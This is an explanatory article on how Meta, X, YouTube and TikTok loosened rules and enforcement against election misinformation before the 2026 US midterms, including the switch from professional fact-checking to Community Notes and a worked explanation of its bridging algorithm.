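# Social media platforms' reduced election protections before the 2026 US midterms

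## The charge and the protections it refers to

Election protections are the measures a social media company takes to stop people from deceiving, intimidating or manipulating voters on its platform. They include rules on what users may post about voting, the staff and software that apply those rules, notices that link to official information, and limits on political advertising. The large American platforms built most of them after Russian operatives posed as Americans on Facebook and Twitter during the 2016 presidential election. They added more for 2020, when the pandemic led tens of millions of people to vote by post. US law requires almost none of these protections, so companies can drop nearly all of them.

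In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, The Guardian quoted experts who said that social media platforms had reduced their efforts to protect voters from manipulative content. Midterms fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 October that Democratic lawmakers had given technology companies a similar warning. Two days later the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, published a detailed assessment of the platforms. Experts who spoke to News From The States in 2025 already expected trouble at the midterms, but they partly blamed the Trump administration, which had rolled back government security programmes. The platforms' cuts are therefore only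 one possible cause of any increase in the falsehoods voters saw in 2026.

Four companies matter most. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. X is the former Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed the next year. Google owns YouTube. TikTok is a short-video app that uses software to pick the clips in each user's main feed. ISD also covers Snapchat, a messaging and video app.

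### From a written rule to a decision about a post

When someone posts that a county has moved its election from Tuesday to Wednesday, the platform's response depends on a series of steps handled by the staff and systems that companies call trust and safety. *US Election Platform Preparedness* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024), written for ISD, documented many of those steps before the 2024 presidential election, and the examples here come from that year.

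The chain starts with a written rule, and all five companies in the ISD study had one that covered the Wednesday post. X, for instance, banned "verifiably false or misleading information about how to participate" in an election.

Next, the platform has to find the post. Software scans uploads for likely violations, and users report what they see. Outside organisations also send tips, and YouTube counted more than 300 government partners and non-governmental organisations in the network that helps it enforce its rules. Popularity can also trigger a check. TikTok reviewed a video again once it passed a certain number of views, and X told ISD that it reviewed trending content. Neither company disclosed the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how many people see a false post before the check begins.

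The next stage is review, in which software can settle clear cases alone and human moderators handle those that need judgement. TikTok added a further stage, in which independent fact-checkers rated a claim true, false or unsubstantiated and TikTok's moderators decided what to do about it.

The company usually removes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, labels it with a warning or a link, or does nothing. Meta, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok removed false voting instructions. X left them up but excluded them from search results, trends and users' main timelines, turned off likes and replies, and told readers that it had limited the post. Frances-Wright and colleagues gave all five companies the same "yes" for acting on such posts, though a reader who followed a direct link could still see the false date on X.

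Platforms also penalized accounts. YouTube gave a warning for the first offense and strikes for later ones, and closed a channel after three strikes within 90 days. Meta blocked an account from posting for 30 days after its tenth strike. X would not disclose its strike system.

Exceptions can undo any of these protections. X sometimes left up politicians' posts that broke its rules because it judged that the public had an interest in seeing them, and Meta did the same for posts it considered "newsworthy". According to Frances-Wright and colleagues, politicians wrote 13% of the posts that Meta left up as newsworthy between June 2022 and June 2023. They objected that such exceptions leave the hardest decisions to executives. The objection is strong in an election because candidates' false claims travel furthest.

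The effect of each outcome also depends on how the product works. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, argue that the same misleading claim behaves differently on a recommended video feed, a network of friends, a private messaging service and a livestream. They recommend that election teams examine five features of a product before deciding what to ban: how it distributes posts, which formats it allows, how users respond to and rework content, how accounts establish credibility, and how attention turns into money. Demotion can deprive a clip of viewers on TikTok, where recommendations supply the audience, but it has no effect on a message that one person forwards to another. A company that replaces removal with demotion therefore loses more protection on some products than on others.

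### What the platforms did from 2020 to 2022

Critics who say platforms have reduced their election protections are usually comparing them with those in place for the 2020 presidential election and the 2022 midterms. Meta, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok all published plans for the 2022 vote, according to a Verge article carried by TechYes.

| Protection | What it did | Examples from 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
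| Voting information centres | Sent users to official details on registration and polling | Facebook ran a Voting Information Center in 2020; Meta planned voting alerts for 2022 |
| Labels on premature victory claims | Told readers that counting was still going on | Facebook and Twitter labelled such posts in 2020; Facebook also refused ads that declared victory early |
| Rules on false fraud claims | Removed, demoted or labelled attacks on the legitimacy of the vote | Facebook, Twitter and TikTok had broad rules before the 2020 vote; YouTube added a ban that December |
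| Emergency measures | Changed ranking or suspended accounts for a limited time during a crisis | Facebook demoted probable election misinformation after the 2020 vote, and suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 |
| Election teams | Brought specialists together to watch for abuse and respond | Meta ran an election operations centre; Google had a global election integrity team in 2022 |
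| Ad pauses | Kept new political claims out of paid posts in the last days | Meta barred new political, electoral and social issue ads in the final week of both campaigns |

The protections of those years had large gaps. *The Long Fuse*, a 2021 report by a coalition of American research groups, compared the platforms' rules before the 2020 vote. In August 2020, as TechYes recounts, YouTube had no comprehensive rule on false voting instructions, incitement to voter fraud or efforts to delegitimise the result. By the end of October it had added one only for voting instructions. Snapchat and Nextdoor, a network for neighbourhoods, did worse, with no comprehensive rule in any of the three areas. Every platform also had trouble with live video.

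Election rules did not guarantee that a platform would be free of false claims either. The Star's *Social media platforms brace for US midterm elections mayhem* (2022) reported that a Facebook search for "election fraud" two weeks before that year's midterms brought up an article claiming that staff at a children's museum in Pennsylvania were brainwashing children to accept stolen elections. The second result accused Democrats of plotting to rig the vote. One search can't establish how often Meta's election measures failed, but it shows that they were failing on an obvious query while they were still in place.

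Platforms also began reducing these protections during this period. In January 2022, nine months before Musk took over, Twitter announced that it no longer applied its civic integrity policy to false claims about the 2020 result. Comparing 2026 with 2020 will therefore show a larger reduction than comparing it with 2022, and Musk's takeover did not cause that difference.

### ISD's assessments of 2024 and 2026

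ISD has assessed the platforms before both national elections since then. For the 2024 study, Frances-Wright and colleagues used 39 questions to assess the published policies of Meta, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, and added information the companies gave them directly. The questions covered false information, political ads, hate speech and violence, staffing, transparency, and state-controlled media. The answers below are the most relevant to the 2026 charge.

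| Question in 2024 | Meta | X | YouTube | Snapchat | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or demotes false voting instructions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes or demotes false claims of widespread fraud? | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes false claims about the 2020 result, or points users to accurate information? | Partial | No | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Works with outside fact-checkers? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
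| Has a dedicated US election team? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cut election staff since 2022? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Gives outside researchers access to data? | Partial | Partial | Partial | No | Partial |

By September 2024, every company still had a rule against false claims about how to vote. Protections were weaker against false claims about the honesty of the count, and weaker still when those claims concerned a past election. Meta and X had also cut election staff before the 2024 campaign, so the 2026 critics were describing a process that had begun at least two years earlier.

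Some of the "yes" answers have weak support. Meta got its "yes" on fraud for banning misinformation about "whether a vote will be counted", which is narrower than banning false claims of fraud. YouTube got one on fact-checking mainly for displaying fact-checks that publishers had tagged for search engines, whereas Meta had 11 American partners rating posts on its platforms. The evidence that Google had a dedicated election team was a statement from 2022. The main limitation is that the questions measured what companies had promised. ISD planned to study separately whether they kept those promises.

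The Institute for Strategic Dialogue published the new assessment on 22 October 2026, twelve days before the vote. *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), by Hannah Wallinger, Valeria de la Fuente, Samantha Fagone and Max Read, covers the same companies: Meta's Facebook and Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. It again examines policies, public commitments and product features to assess how well they protect political debate, the integrity of the election and public safety.

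They call the 2026 midterms the first US election with AI built into every major social media platform. They mean the companies' own chatbots, image and video generators, and AI systems that moderate posts. Some of these features arrived only months before the vote. The central finding is that the companies' disclosure has not kept up, with little revealed about how the features work, how they are tested, or how far the systems have replaced human reviewers. Outside researchers get little or no access, and each company decides whether to grant it.

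The authors say platforms have reduced human oversight by scaling back professional fact-checking and trust and safety teams, and rely instead on automated systems and notes written by users. They grant that these methods can work at a larger scale, but call relying on them as the main form of oversight in a fast-moving campaign "an untested proposition".

That phrase fits Meta better than X. ISD's own 2024 study recorded that X was already using Community Notes, its system of user-written context, instead of outside fact-checkers during that year's presidential election. Meta's American users still had professional fact-checks in 2024, and the 2026 midterms were the first national election without them on Facebook and Instagram.

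The largest change since the 2024 study is in human oversight. In 2024, four of the five companies worked with fact-checkers in some form, and ISD could confirm staffing cuts only at Meta and X. Two years later, ISD describes a retreat from professional review as a general trend among platforms. Meta's "yes" on fact-checkers no longer holds in the United States, where the company ended its programme in 2025.

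In 2024, ISD's Frances-Wright and colleagues worried about AI content that users and advertisers uploaded. They found that definitions of manipulated media were vague and that platforms relied too much on people disclosing their use of AI. ISD's 2026 assessment also covers the AI that the platforms themselves supply. A worse verdict on AI in 2026 would therefore not prove that any company had weakened an existing protection, because it could equally mean that companies had added products faster than safeguards.

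The companies' secrecy has persisted since 2024, when it was already among ISD's most serious complaints in every area the institute examined, and companies would not give the size of their election teams. In both years, ISD contrasted the United States with Europe. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large platforms, the European Commission issued election guidelines and ran stress tests with the companies before the 2024 European Parliament elections, and vetted researchers have a legal right to data. The United States has nothing comparable, which limits what anyone, including ISD, can establish about the charge. A deleted rule leaves a public trace, but a smaller review team or a less sensitive detection system may leave none.

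### Three meanings of "scaled back"

Critics use "scaled back" for at least three different changes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A company can repeal a rule and allow posts it used to forbid. YouTube did this in June 2023, when it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. Repeal is the easiest change to prove, because anyone with an old copy of the policy can compare it with the current one. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a dated list from the University of Pittsburgh, helps with this comparison and records both loosened and tightened rules. In May 2024 TikTok tightened its policies on government-controlled media, and in mid-2024 Meta lifted its remaining restrictions on Trump's accounts. A missing policy page does not necessarily mean that the rule was repealed. TikTok took down a web page that described its ban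 on false claims of voter fraud, then told ISD that the ban still stood.

A company can also keep a rule and enforce it less. Twitter kept its civic integrity policy in 2022 after it stopped applying the policy to claims about the 2020 election. In September 2023 X appeared to cut half of its election integrity team but kept its ban on false voting instructions. Neither change alone shows how many false posts stayed up. A small team with good software might match a large one, and a fall in removals could mean that fewer people broke the rule. The best evidence comes from outsiders who report or submit posts that break a rule and count how many the platform acts on.

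The remaining possibility is replacement, where a company swaps one method for another with roughly the same purpose. Meta and X have both replaced professional fact-checking with notes by users (The Express Tribune, 2026). Until 2024, Meta also removed videos deceptively edited to show people saying things they hadn't said, but the policy didn't cover videos that faked what people did. After criticism from its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, Meta switched that year to putting "AI info" labels on a wider range of images, audio and video. The new policy covered more material but took weaker action on each item. Whether that counts as a reduction depends on whether viewers notice the labels and believe them.

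When a platform replaces one protection, it can be easy to miss that it has removed another. When Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, it replaced the fact-checkers' labels with user-written notes, but it did not replace the demotion of posts rated "false".

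## Rules on false election claims and limits on their spread

False instructions about voting can cause people to lose their vote, while false claims that an election was stolen dispute its result. In 2026, Meta, YouTube and TikTok still said they removed false voting instructions, and X still banned them. Of the four, only TikTok still named false claims about an election's outcome in its rules, at least until a rewrite in late September. Most of the loosening happened between 2022 and 2025, before the midterm campaign began.

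### False instructions about voting

Meta's rules on false claims about voting are about as strict as they were in 2020. As of August 2026, its *Misinformation* policy called for removing false claims about "the dates, locations, times and methods for voting", who can vote, and "whether a vote will be counted". Facebook (2020) published nearly the same list before that year's presidential election. Meta has since added false claims about polling place conditions that would make it impossible to vote, if an election authority confirms that the claims are false.

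Meta has narrowed one of its rules. In 2020 Facebook prohibited any claim that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was at a polling place. Meta now removes such claims only if they are "false or unverified". The change is reasonable, since the old wording would have let Facebook remove a true warning. It also means Meta must decide within hours whether anyone has verified a report about armed agents.

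Meta's separate *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* policy covers intimidation. Meta removes claims that voting may lead to arrest or deportation, calls for coordinated interference, and threats to watch voters that include language such as "Let's show them who's boss!" But Meta lists all three among the rules that need "additional information and/or context to enforce", so a moderator who sees only the post may be unable to act on it.

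YouTube has kept its rules too. In March 2026, its *Elections misinformation policies* prohibited videos that mislead people about when, where or how to vote, and "false claims that could materially discourage voting". They also prohibited false claims that a candidate is dead, too young or not a citizen, and calls to obstruct voting, for example by deliberately creating long lines. YouTube already had rules on voter suppression and candidate eligibility in October 2020. Richardson (2026), writing for Google in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, restated the ban on misleading voters that September. However, YouTube may make exceptions for campaign speeches, so a false claim that it would remove from an ordinary user's video can stay up when a candidate makes it in a speech.

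TikTok's clearest statement in the final weeks of the midterm campaign was an 8 October post about South Africa's local elections, which said the platform removes "false information about how and when to vote" (TikTok, 2026). Its plan for the US midterms, published on 5 October, included closer monitoring of false information, according to *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026). The South African post is only indirect evidence of the rules for American users, because a new joint venture has run the US app since January 2026.

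Unlike the other platforms, X leaves false voting instructions up, and it has weakened the penalty it used to promise. X stated in its *Civic integrity policy* (2023) that "we will apply labels to violative posts". Under *Civic Integrity* (2025), the version in force since November 2025, X reserves its label for "critical escalations", a term it does not define. A labeled post remains visible only on its author's profile. But reporting a post under "Civic Integrity" now prompts a request for a Community Note, and X states that notes do not "trigger removals, labels, or reduced distribution".

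Sifaoui (2025) concluded in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* that the rewrite broadened the policy's scope while moving enforcement from labels to context supplied by users. A post telling a county's voters to vote on Wednesday still breaks X's rules. Unless X escalates it, the only consequence may be a note, which appears only if enough contributors with different views rate it helpful.

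### Claims that someone stole an election

Twitter was the first of the four to loosen its rules on stolen-election claims. Before the 2020 vote, it had begun labelling more false claims about the election. ITPro's *Twitter expands civic integrity policy ahead of US election* reported that labelled tweets would be less visible, though an account's followers could still see and retweet them. In January 2022, Twitter stopped acting on false claims about the 2020 result but kept its protections for new elections. That August, The Washington Times (2022) reported that Twitter might label "misleading claims" about the outcome of the coming midterms and would not recommend them. The newspaper saw this as a sign of more censorship of political speech.

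The protection for new elections weakened when X rewrote the policy in August and September 2023. The new opening statement named posts that suppress turnout, mislead people about how to vote or "lead to offline violence during an election", but did not mention results. None of the three categories in the November 2025 version covers results either. That version bans misleading claims about "the actions of officials or entities executing those civic processes", which X could stretch to cover an accusation of rigging but is not obliged to.

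Meta had less to repeal, because Facebook's 2020 rules did not ban ordinary posts that alleged fraud. Facebook labeled those posts and demoted the ones that fact-checkers rated false, but it refused ads that called a lawful method of voting or counting "inherently fraudulent or corrupt". In November 2022, according to Pitt Cyber, Meta changed its advertising policy to allow claims that the 2020 election was stolen. In the United States, it now relies on Community Notes to address most other false claims.

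Meta argues that it could not enforce a general ban on misinformation because facts change quickly, people have different information, and the company lacks perfect knowledge. This argument is convincing for breaking news but much weaker for certified election results, because officials have already counted and checked the votes and any moderator can look up the result.

In February 2020, Axios' *YouTube adjusts line on political misinformation* (2020) reported that YouTube's content policies did not ban political falsehoods as such. YouTube later began removing false claims of widespread fraud, but only for videos posted after 9 December 2020, five weeks after the presidential election. It lifted this ban for past US presidential elections in June 2023 but kept it for some other countries. Its June 2024 policy still prohibited false claims that "widespread fraud, errors or glitches occurred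 in certain past elections", if those elections had chosen a head of government.

*YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections* (Duong, 2025) documents the end of that clause for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The clause once covered German federal elections and American and Brazilian presidential elections. YouTube deleted Brazil, the last remaining example, in August 2025, about 13 months before the country's next presidential election.

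YouTube's clause applied only to elections for heads of government, and the midterms fill seats in Congress. Even if YouTube had put the United States back on its 2024 list, the clause would not have covered a false claim that fraud decided a Senate race. The repeal therefore removed no protection for midterm results, but it let people repeat falsehoods about 2020 throughout the 2026 campaign.

In September 2025 YouTube also said it would let creators return if it had banned them under its election and COVID-19 policies. This offer went further than repealing a rule, because it reversed penalties YouTube had already imposed. A creator who lost a channel for claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election could return and repeat the claim without getting a strike. The effect on voters depends on how many creators accepted the offer and how much of their old audience they recovered.

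TikTok kept the broadest rule. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) banned misinformation about "the processes to count ballots and certify elections" and about final results. In April 2024, TikTok (2024) reworded its general statement to forbid misinformation that could interfere with voting, "disrupt the peaceful transfer of power" or cause violence. Under this wording, moderators must judge a claim's likely harm as well as its truth.

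*Misinformation and Civic Integrity Prohibition* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quoted TikTok's rule in July 2026 as covering falsehoods about voting procedures, voter eligibility and "the outcome of an election". Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) recorded that TikTok posted a notice in August saying it would update its guidelines on 24 September, less than six weeks before the midterms. The July quotation is therefore good evidence of TikTok's rule over the summer but weaker evidence of its rule on election day.

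That update is the main change of 2026. As of August, Meta's change log for its misinformation policy showed no dated revision after April 2025, and X's policy dates from November 2025. Critics were right in October 2026 to say that platforms had weakened their rules on false claims, but the companies had made nearly all of those changes at least eleven months earlier.

### Limits on how far a claim spreads

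A rule against a false claim matters less if few people see the claim, and ranking software decides much of what people see on these platforms. The software scores the available posts for each user, largely by how likely that person is to watch or respond, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. A company can limit the spread of a false claim by lowering the score of a post that makes it, or by keeping the post out of recommendations, without removing the post.

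Facebook used this power most aggressively in November 2020, when it activated emergency "break the glass" measures in response to election misinformation and unrest. Among other steps, it demoted posts that were probably election misinformation, without waiting for anyone to establish that each one was false. This let Facebook act quickly in a crisis, but it could also demote accurate posts, which is a good reason to keep such measures temporary. Around the same time, Twitter altered its feeds and steered users from retweets, which pass a post on unchanged, to quote tweets, which invite them to add a comment first.

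TikTok has kept a similar option. In its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed in April, the company said it may take "additional, temporary actions" during crises that threaten civic processes. In its midterm plan, published in February, Meta (2026) promised real-time monitoring by its Election Operations Center but listed no emergency ranking changes. Meta may have prepared some without announcing them, but election officials had no public commitment to hold it to.

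Meta also used to temporarily reduce the distribution of some suspicious posts while fact-checkers reviewed them. It kept a post demoted if fact-checkers rated it false and otherwise restored its distribution. Meta ended the temporary limits in August 2024. After that, a false post could spread without this restriction until fact-checkers rated it. Five months later, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, along with the lasting demotion of posts rated false.

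A serious objection to limiting a claim's spread before anyone has checked it is that the company will sometimes hold back a true story. In October 2020, Facebook and Twitter both limited the circulation of a New York Post article about Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Pitt Cyber attributes both decisions to rules on hacked material, not to a pending fact-check, but the risk was the same, because a company that wrongly suppresses reporting just before a vote may influence the election. If a company waits for a fact-check before acting, however, the correction may reach people after they have voted. A short delay with a fixed time limit would have reduced both risks, but Meta chose to drop the delay altogether.

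TikTok kept its limit on recommending posts during a fact-check, but loosened the wording. In 2023 it made potentially harmful misinformation ineligible for the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, while the fact-check was under way. Its 2024 wording was that such posts "may" be ineligible. In October 2026 TikTok told South African users that if it could not immediately verify a claim, for instance while officials were still counting votes, it would label the video, ask people to reconsider before sharing it, and stop recommending it.

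Meta's limits on political posts in general applied whether or not a post was true. Facebook began testing feeds with less political content in February 2021. In February 2024 Meta stopped recommending political content on Instagram and Threads, and that September a setting let Facebook users adjust how much they saw. In January 2025 the company returned to personalising political content according to each user's interests.

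That reversal may have benefits as well as harms. The old limit reduced the reach of fraud claims, but also of candidates, local reporters and people correcting those claims. Personalisation gives all of them a larger audience. But users who have already watched a few claims about rigged machines are the most likely to see more, and they may never see the corrections.

### One post under the rules of 2020 and 2026

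Suppose an ordinary user posts on election day that "the machines in this county switched votes". The post gives no voting instructions and doesn't tell anyone to stay home. Officials will later find it false, but nobody has checked it yet. The table applies each company's published rules to this post, though a moderator might decide differently.

| Platform | Election day 2020 | Election day 2026 |
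|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Stays up, probably with a link to voting information; Facebook demotes it if fact-checkers rate it false | Stays up with no fact-check demotion; a Community Note may appear |
| Twitter, now X | Stays up with a label and less visibility | Stays up; a report requests a Community Note, and X restricts the post only if it escalates the case |
| YouTube | Stays up | Stays up |
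| TikTok | Fact-checkers may review it, and TikTok can remove it or limit its reach | TikTok labels it and stops recommending it while the claim is unverified, and may remove it once fact-checkers find it false |

On Facebook, Meta bans false claims about "whether a vote will be counted", but the post alleges that the machines counted votes for the wrong candidate. A strict moderator could remove it in either year, though under the more natural reading of the rule, it would stay up. In 2020, Facebook would have rejected a paid ad containing the same sentence, because the sentence calls the count corrupt.

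X's current wording fits the post better than Meta's does. X lists misleading claims about "equipment problems" at voting locations during election periods, but only as an example of information meant to intimidate people or dissuade them from voting. A post about switched votes is unlikely to discourage turnout if it appears after the polls close. Even if X's staff agreed that the post broke the rule, they could restrict it only if they treated it as a critical escalation.

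On 3 November 2020, YouTube would have allowed a video falsely claiming fraud in one county. After 9 December, it was removing false claims of widespread fraud, but it might still have left the video up unless the maker presented the county as part of a wider fraud. By 2026, YouTube also allowed false claims of widespread fraud.

TikTok's 2023 wording covered the post most clearly because it named the process of counting ballots. The July 2026 wording refers to the outcome, so removal would depend on whether moderators interpreted a claim about one county's machines as a claim about who won.

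But if the user adds "so nobody can vote here", Meta should remove the post once an election authority confirms that it is false, and YouTube should remove it for discouraging people from voting. Meta's wait for confirmation protects voters who report a machine that really has failed, but it also leaves false reports online until the county office replies, on a day when the polls are open for only about twelve hours.

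On 31 October 2024, five days before the presidential election, a video appeared to show a voting machine in Kentucky changing a vote from Donald Trump to Kamala Harris. Corbeil and Ferentinos traced its spread across platforms. It reached 6.1 million views on TikTok. The podcaster Joe Rogan reposted it on X, asking whether it showed a broken machine or fraud, and millions of people saw his post. Copies spread on Facebook and Instagram in English and Spanish, and by the next day the allegation was on Threads.

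Election officials investigated and found no evidence of vote switching. The machine printed a paper ballot for the voter to check before casting it, and her final ballot showed the choices she intended. TikTok's rules at the time allowed it to keep unverified election claims out of the For You feed. It either did not do so with this video or acted too late to stop it from reaching a very large audience.

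## How fact-checking worked and how Community Notes works

In 2024, professional fact-checkers could still rate copies of the Kentucky video that reached Facebook and Instagram. By 2026, ordinary users had taken over that work in the United States.

### Third-party fact-checking on Meta's platforms

Meta began third-party fact-checking in late 2016. It contracted with independent organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession. The fact-checkers rated posts, and Meta decided what to do about them. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defined each rating, but Meta did not change a rating once a fact-checker had given it.

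Meta's software helped to find posts to check. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, it used signals that included user reports that a post was false and comments that expressed disbelief. Fact-checkers could also choose any public post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads themselves, including ads. They then did reporting work, such as calling sources, consulting public data and authenticating images.

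Politicians were the main exception. Under a rule that Facebook publicised in September 2019, fact-checkers did not rate what candidates, office-holders and parties said in their own posts and ads. Facebook could still label and demote previously debunked links, photos and videos that politicians shared. A candidate could therefore write that machines were switching votes without getting the "false" label that a voter could get for the same sentence.

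For everyone else, the consequences depended on the rating.

| Rating | Typical post | Notice on the post | Reach | Use in ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | A claim with no basis in fact, such as an invented quotation | Yes | Cut sharply | Banned |
| Altered | A misleadingly edited photo, recording or video | Yes | Cut sharply | Banned |
| Partly False | A post with some factual errors | Yes | Cut less | Banned |
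| Missing Context | A post that could mislead without more information | Yes | Not cut in the feed, but Meta stopped recommending the post | Banned |
| Satire or True | A joke, or an accurate claim | No, though Facebook attached the fact-checker's article | Unchanged | Allowed |

If two organisations gave the same post different ratings, Meta applied the one with the lighter penalty. It also warned people who were about to share a rated post and notified those who had already shared it.

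One rating could cover thousands of posts, because Meta's software looked for identical and nearly identical copies and added the notice to them. It generally did not label posts that made the same claim in different words, since a small change in wording can make a false claim true. The system therefore worked better against a viral video than against a rumour that people retold in their own words.

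Users could also choose to see debunked posts in their usual place in the feed, with only the warning label. Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported before the 2024 election that Meta had added this "don't reduce" setting.

Accounts that kept sharing falsehoods faced wider penalties. Under *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, which still applies in other countries, Meta moves all of a repeat offender's posts lower in people's feeds for 90 days. Pages, groups and websites also lose the right to advertise and earn money. *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) announced that individuals' Facebook accounts would lose reach too. For a partisan site that depended on Facebook traffic, these penalties were probably a bigger deterrent than a label on one article.

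According to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation, people could dispute a rating or correct the post and have the fact-checker lift the rating. This gave publishers a reason to fix their errors, because a correction could restore their reach.

### What Meta announced on 7 January 2025

Meta says it should not be the arbiter of truth. On 7 January 2025, it announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduce Community Notes, and it made the change over the next few months.

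Meta began testing Community Notes on 18 March, according to Roth's *Facebook, Instagram, and Threads start testing Community Notes next week*. At first, it hid the notes from the public. In its penalty rules of 7 April, Meta said it would stop demoting fact-checked posts for people in the United States "during this transition period". It would also stop giving strikes to American accounts that shared such posts. Meta kept the option of demoting some hoaxes, mainly commercial ones.

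Meta was still introducing notes when it made those changes, so Americans lost the old limit on reach before the replacement was fully working.

Fact-checkers continue to rate posts outside the United States. As of September 2026, Meta had fully launched notes only in the United States, though it had begun testing them in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites news reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts abroad for 2026 with less money.

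### How a note gets onto a post

According to Meta's *Community Notes*, which the company updated on 9 September 2026, contributors must be over 18 and based in a country that has the feature. Their accounts must be more than six months old, in good standing, and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Facebook Pages can also join.

X also requires a six-month-old account and a verified phone number, but makes newcomers rate other people's notes before they write any. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors may write once their rating score reaches 5. The score rises when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and falls when it doesn't. This keeps out some careless writers, but gives newcomers a reason to guess what the consensus will be.

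On Meta's platforms, a note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Contributors can attach notes to most public posts, including those by politicians and Meta's own executives, and Meta lists no exception for opinions. Notes can therefore correct more kinds of posts than fact-checking did, including a candidate's own statements.

Fact-checkers could rate ads from advocacy groups, and Meta refused ads whose content fact-checkers had found misleading. Community Notes contributors can't add notes to ads, so the end of fact-checking removed a check on paid claims that Community Notes did not replace.

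Any user can request a note on a post. Meta shows requested posts to contributors, and X alerts its most successful note writers when a post gets enough requests. After a contributor proposes a note, other contributors rate it "helpful" or "not helpful", or, on X, "somewhat helpful". Meta ignores a person's ratings until they have submitted ten. On both platforms, a note becomes public only if enough contributors who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

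Under its March 2025 rules, X waits at least 30 minutes after a note first qualifies before showing it, to collect more ratings. If its software predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status, the wait can last up to three hours. The delay prevents notes from appearing and then vanishing, but the post circulates without a correction in the meantime.

On Meta's platforms, a published note appears under the post and its reshares. Like X, Meta does not demote a post for having a note. Meta also gives the author no strike or other penalty, though it keeps ads from appearing next to posts with notes.

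Copies of a post are harder to label than they were under fact-checking. When Meta's software finds a nearly identical post, contributors must agree that the note belongs on it. The software matches posts only within one app, so a video copied from Facebook to Instagram needs a separate note.

When a post receives a note, Meta notifies some of the people who had already reposted or commented on it. X was still working on a similar alert in July 2026 (Mehrotra, 2026, *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*). Such alerts matter because a false post can reach most of its audience before a note appears.

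On Meta's platforms, an author who objects to a note can request a review by different contributors, and the note stays up during the review. New ratings can also remove a note during its first two weeks, after which Meta locks its status.

Organised groups can try to remove a note by rating it unhelpful. The Columbia Journalism Review described an X note that became "helpful" about three hours after someone proposed it. The account behind the false post then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful, and the note disappeared after about a day. The appeal may not have caused this, since ordinary ratings can also remove a note. Researchers at the review's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and another.

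X has since added a defence that compares a promising note's score with the ratings of randomly chosen contributors. This should help against groups that try to raise a bad note's score, but it seems less useful against groups that try to lower a good note's score, because the check applies to notes that are about to become public.

### How the bridging algorithm works

Twitter launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021. The first version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large or well-organised camp could get its preferred notes recommended. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper written at Twitter, describes the bridging algorithm that replaced this rule. X still publishes the code, and Meta said in 2025 that it would use X's algorithm too.

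The software records a rating as 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. It then tries to predict every rating with this formula:

**Predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)**

The overall average measures how readily raters in general choose "helpful". Leniency is how far one rater departs from that average. Viewpoint and slant can each be positive or negative, and their product raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ.

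The Community Notes software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings and isn't given their party affiliation. Two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes therefore end up on opposite sides.

The software adjusts these numbers until its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. Wojcik and colleagues also added a penalty for large numbers, with a weight of 0.15 for the average, leniency and the note's own score, but only 0.03 for viewpoint and slant. The software therefore attributes a rating to viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high score of its own only when people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

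In the 2022 version, a note became public if its score was at least 0.40. Notes that scored −0.08 or lower were labeled "not helpful", and those in between stayed labeled "needs more ratings".

For example, suppose the overall average is 0.3, every rater has average leniency, and the raters form two equal camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in the first camp | 100% | 75% |
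| "Helpful" ratings in the second camp | 0% | 75% |
| Mean rating | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Slant | 0.5 | 0 |
| Own score | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Shown to the public? | No | Yes |

The formula gives Note A 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, which matches the ratings. It gives Note B 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 in both camps. The example leaves out the penalties, which would change the exact scores.

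Now suppose the first camp has 90 raters and the second has 10. Note A passes the old 84% rule with 90% "helpful" ratings, while Note B fails with 75%. Each note's score under the bridging formula stays the same, so the public sees Note B and not Note A. A camp therefore can't control which notes appear just by recruiting more raters who share its views.

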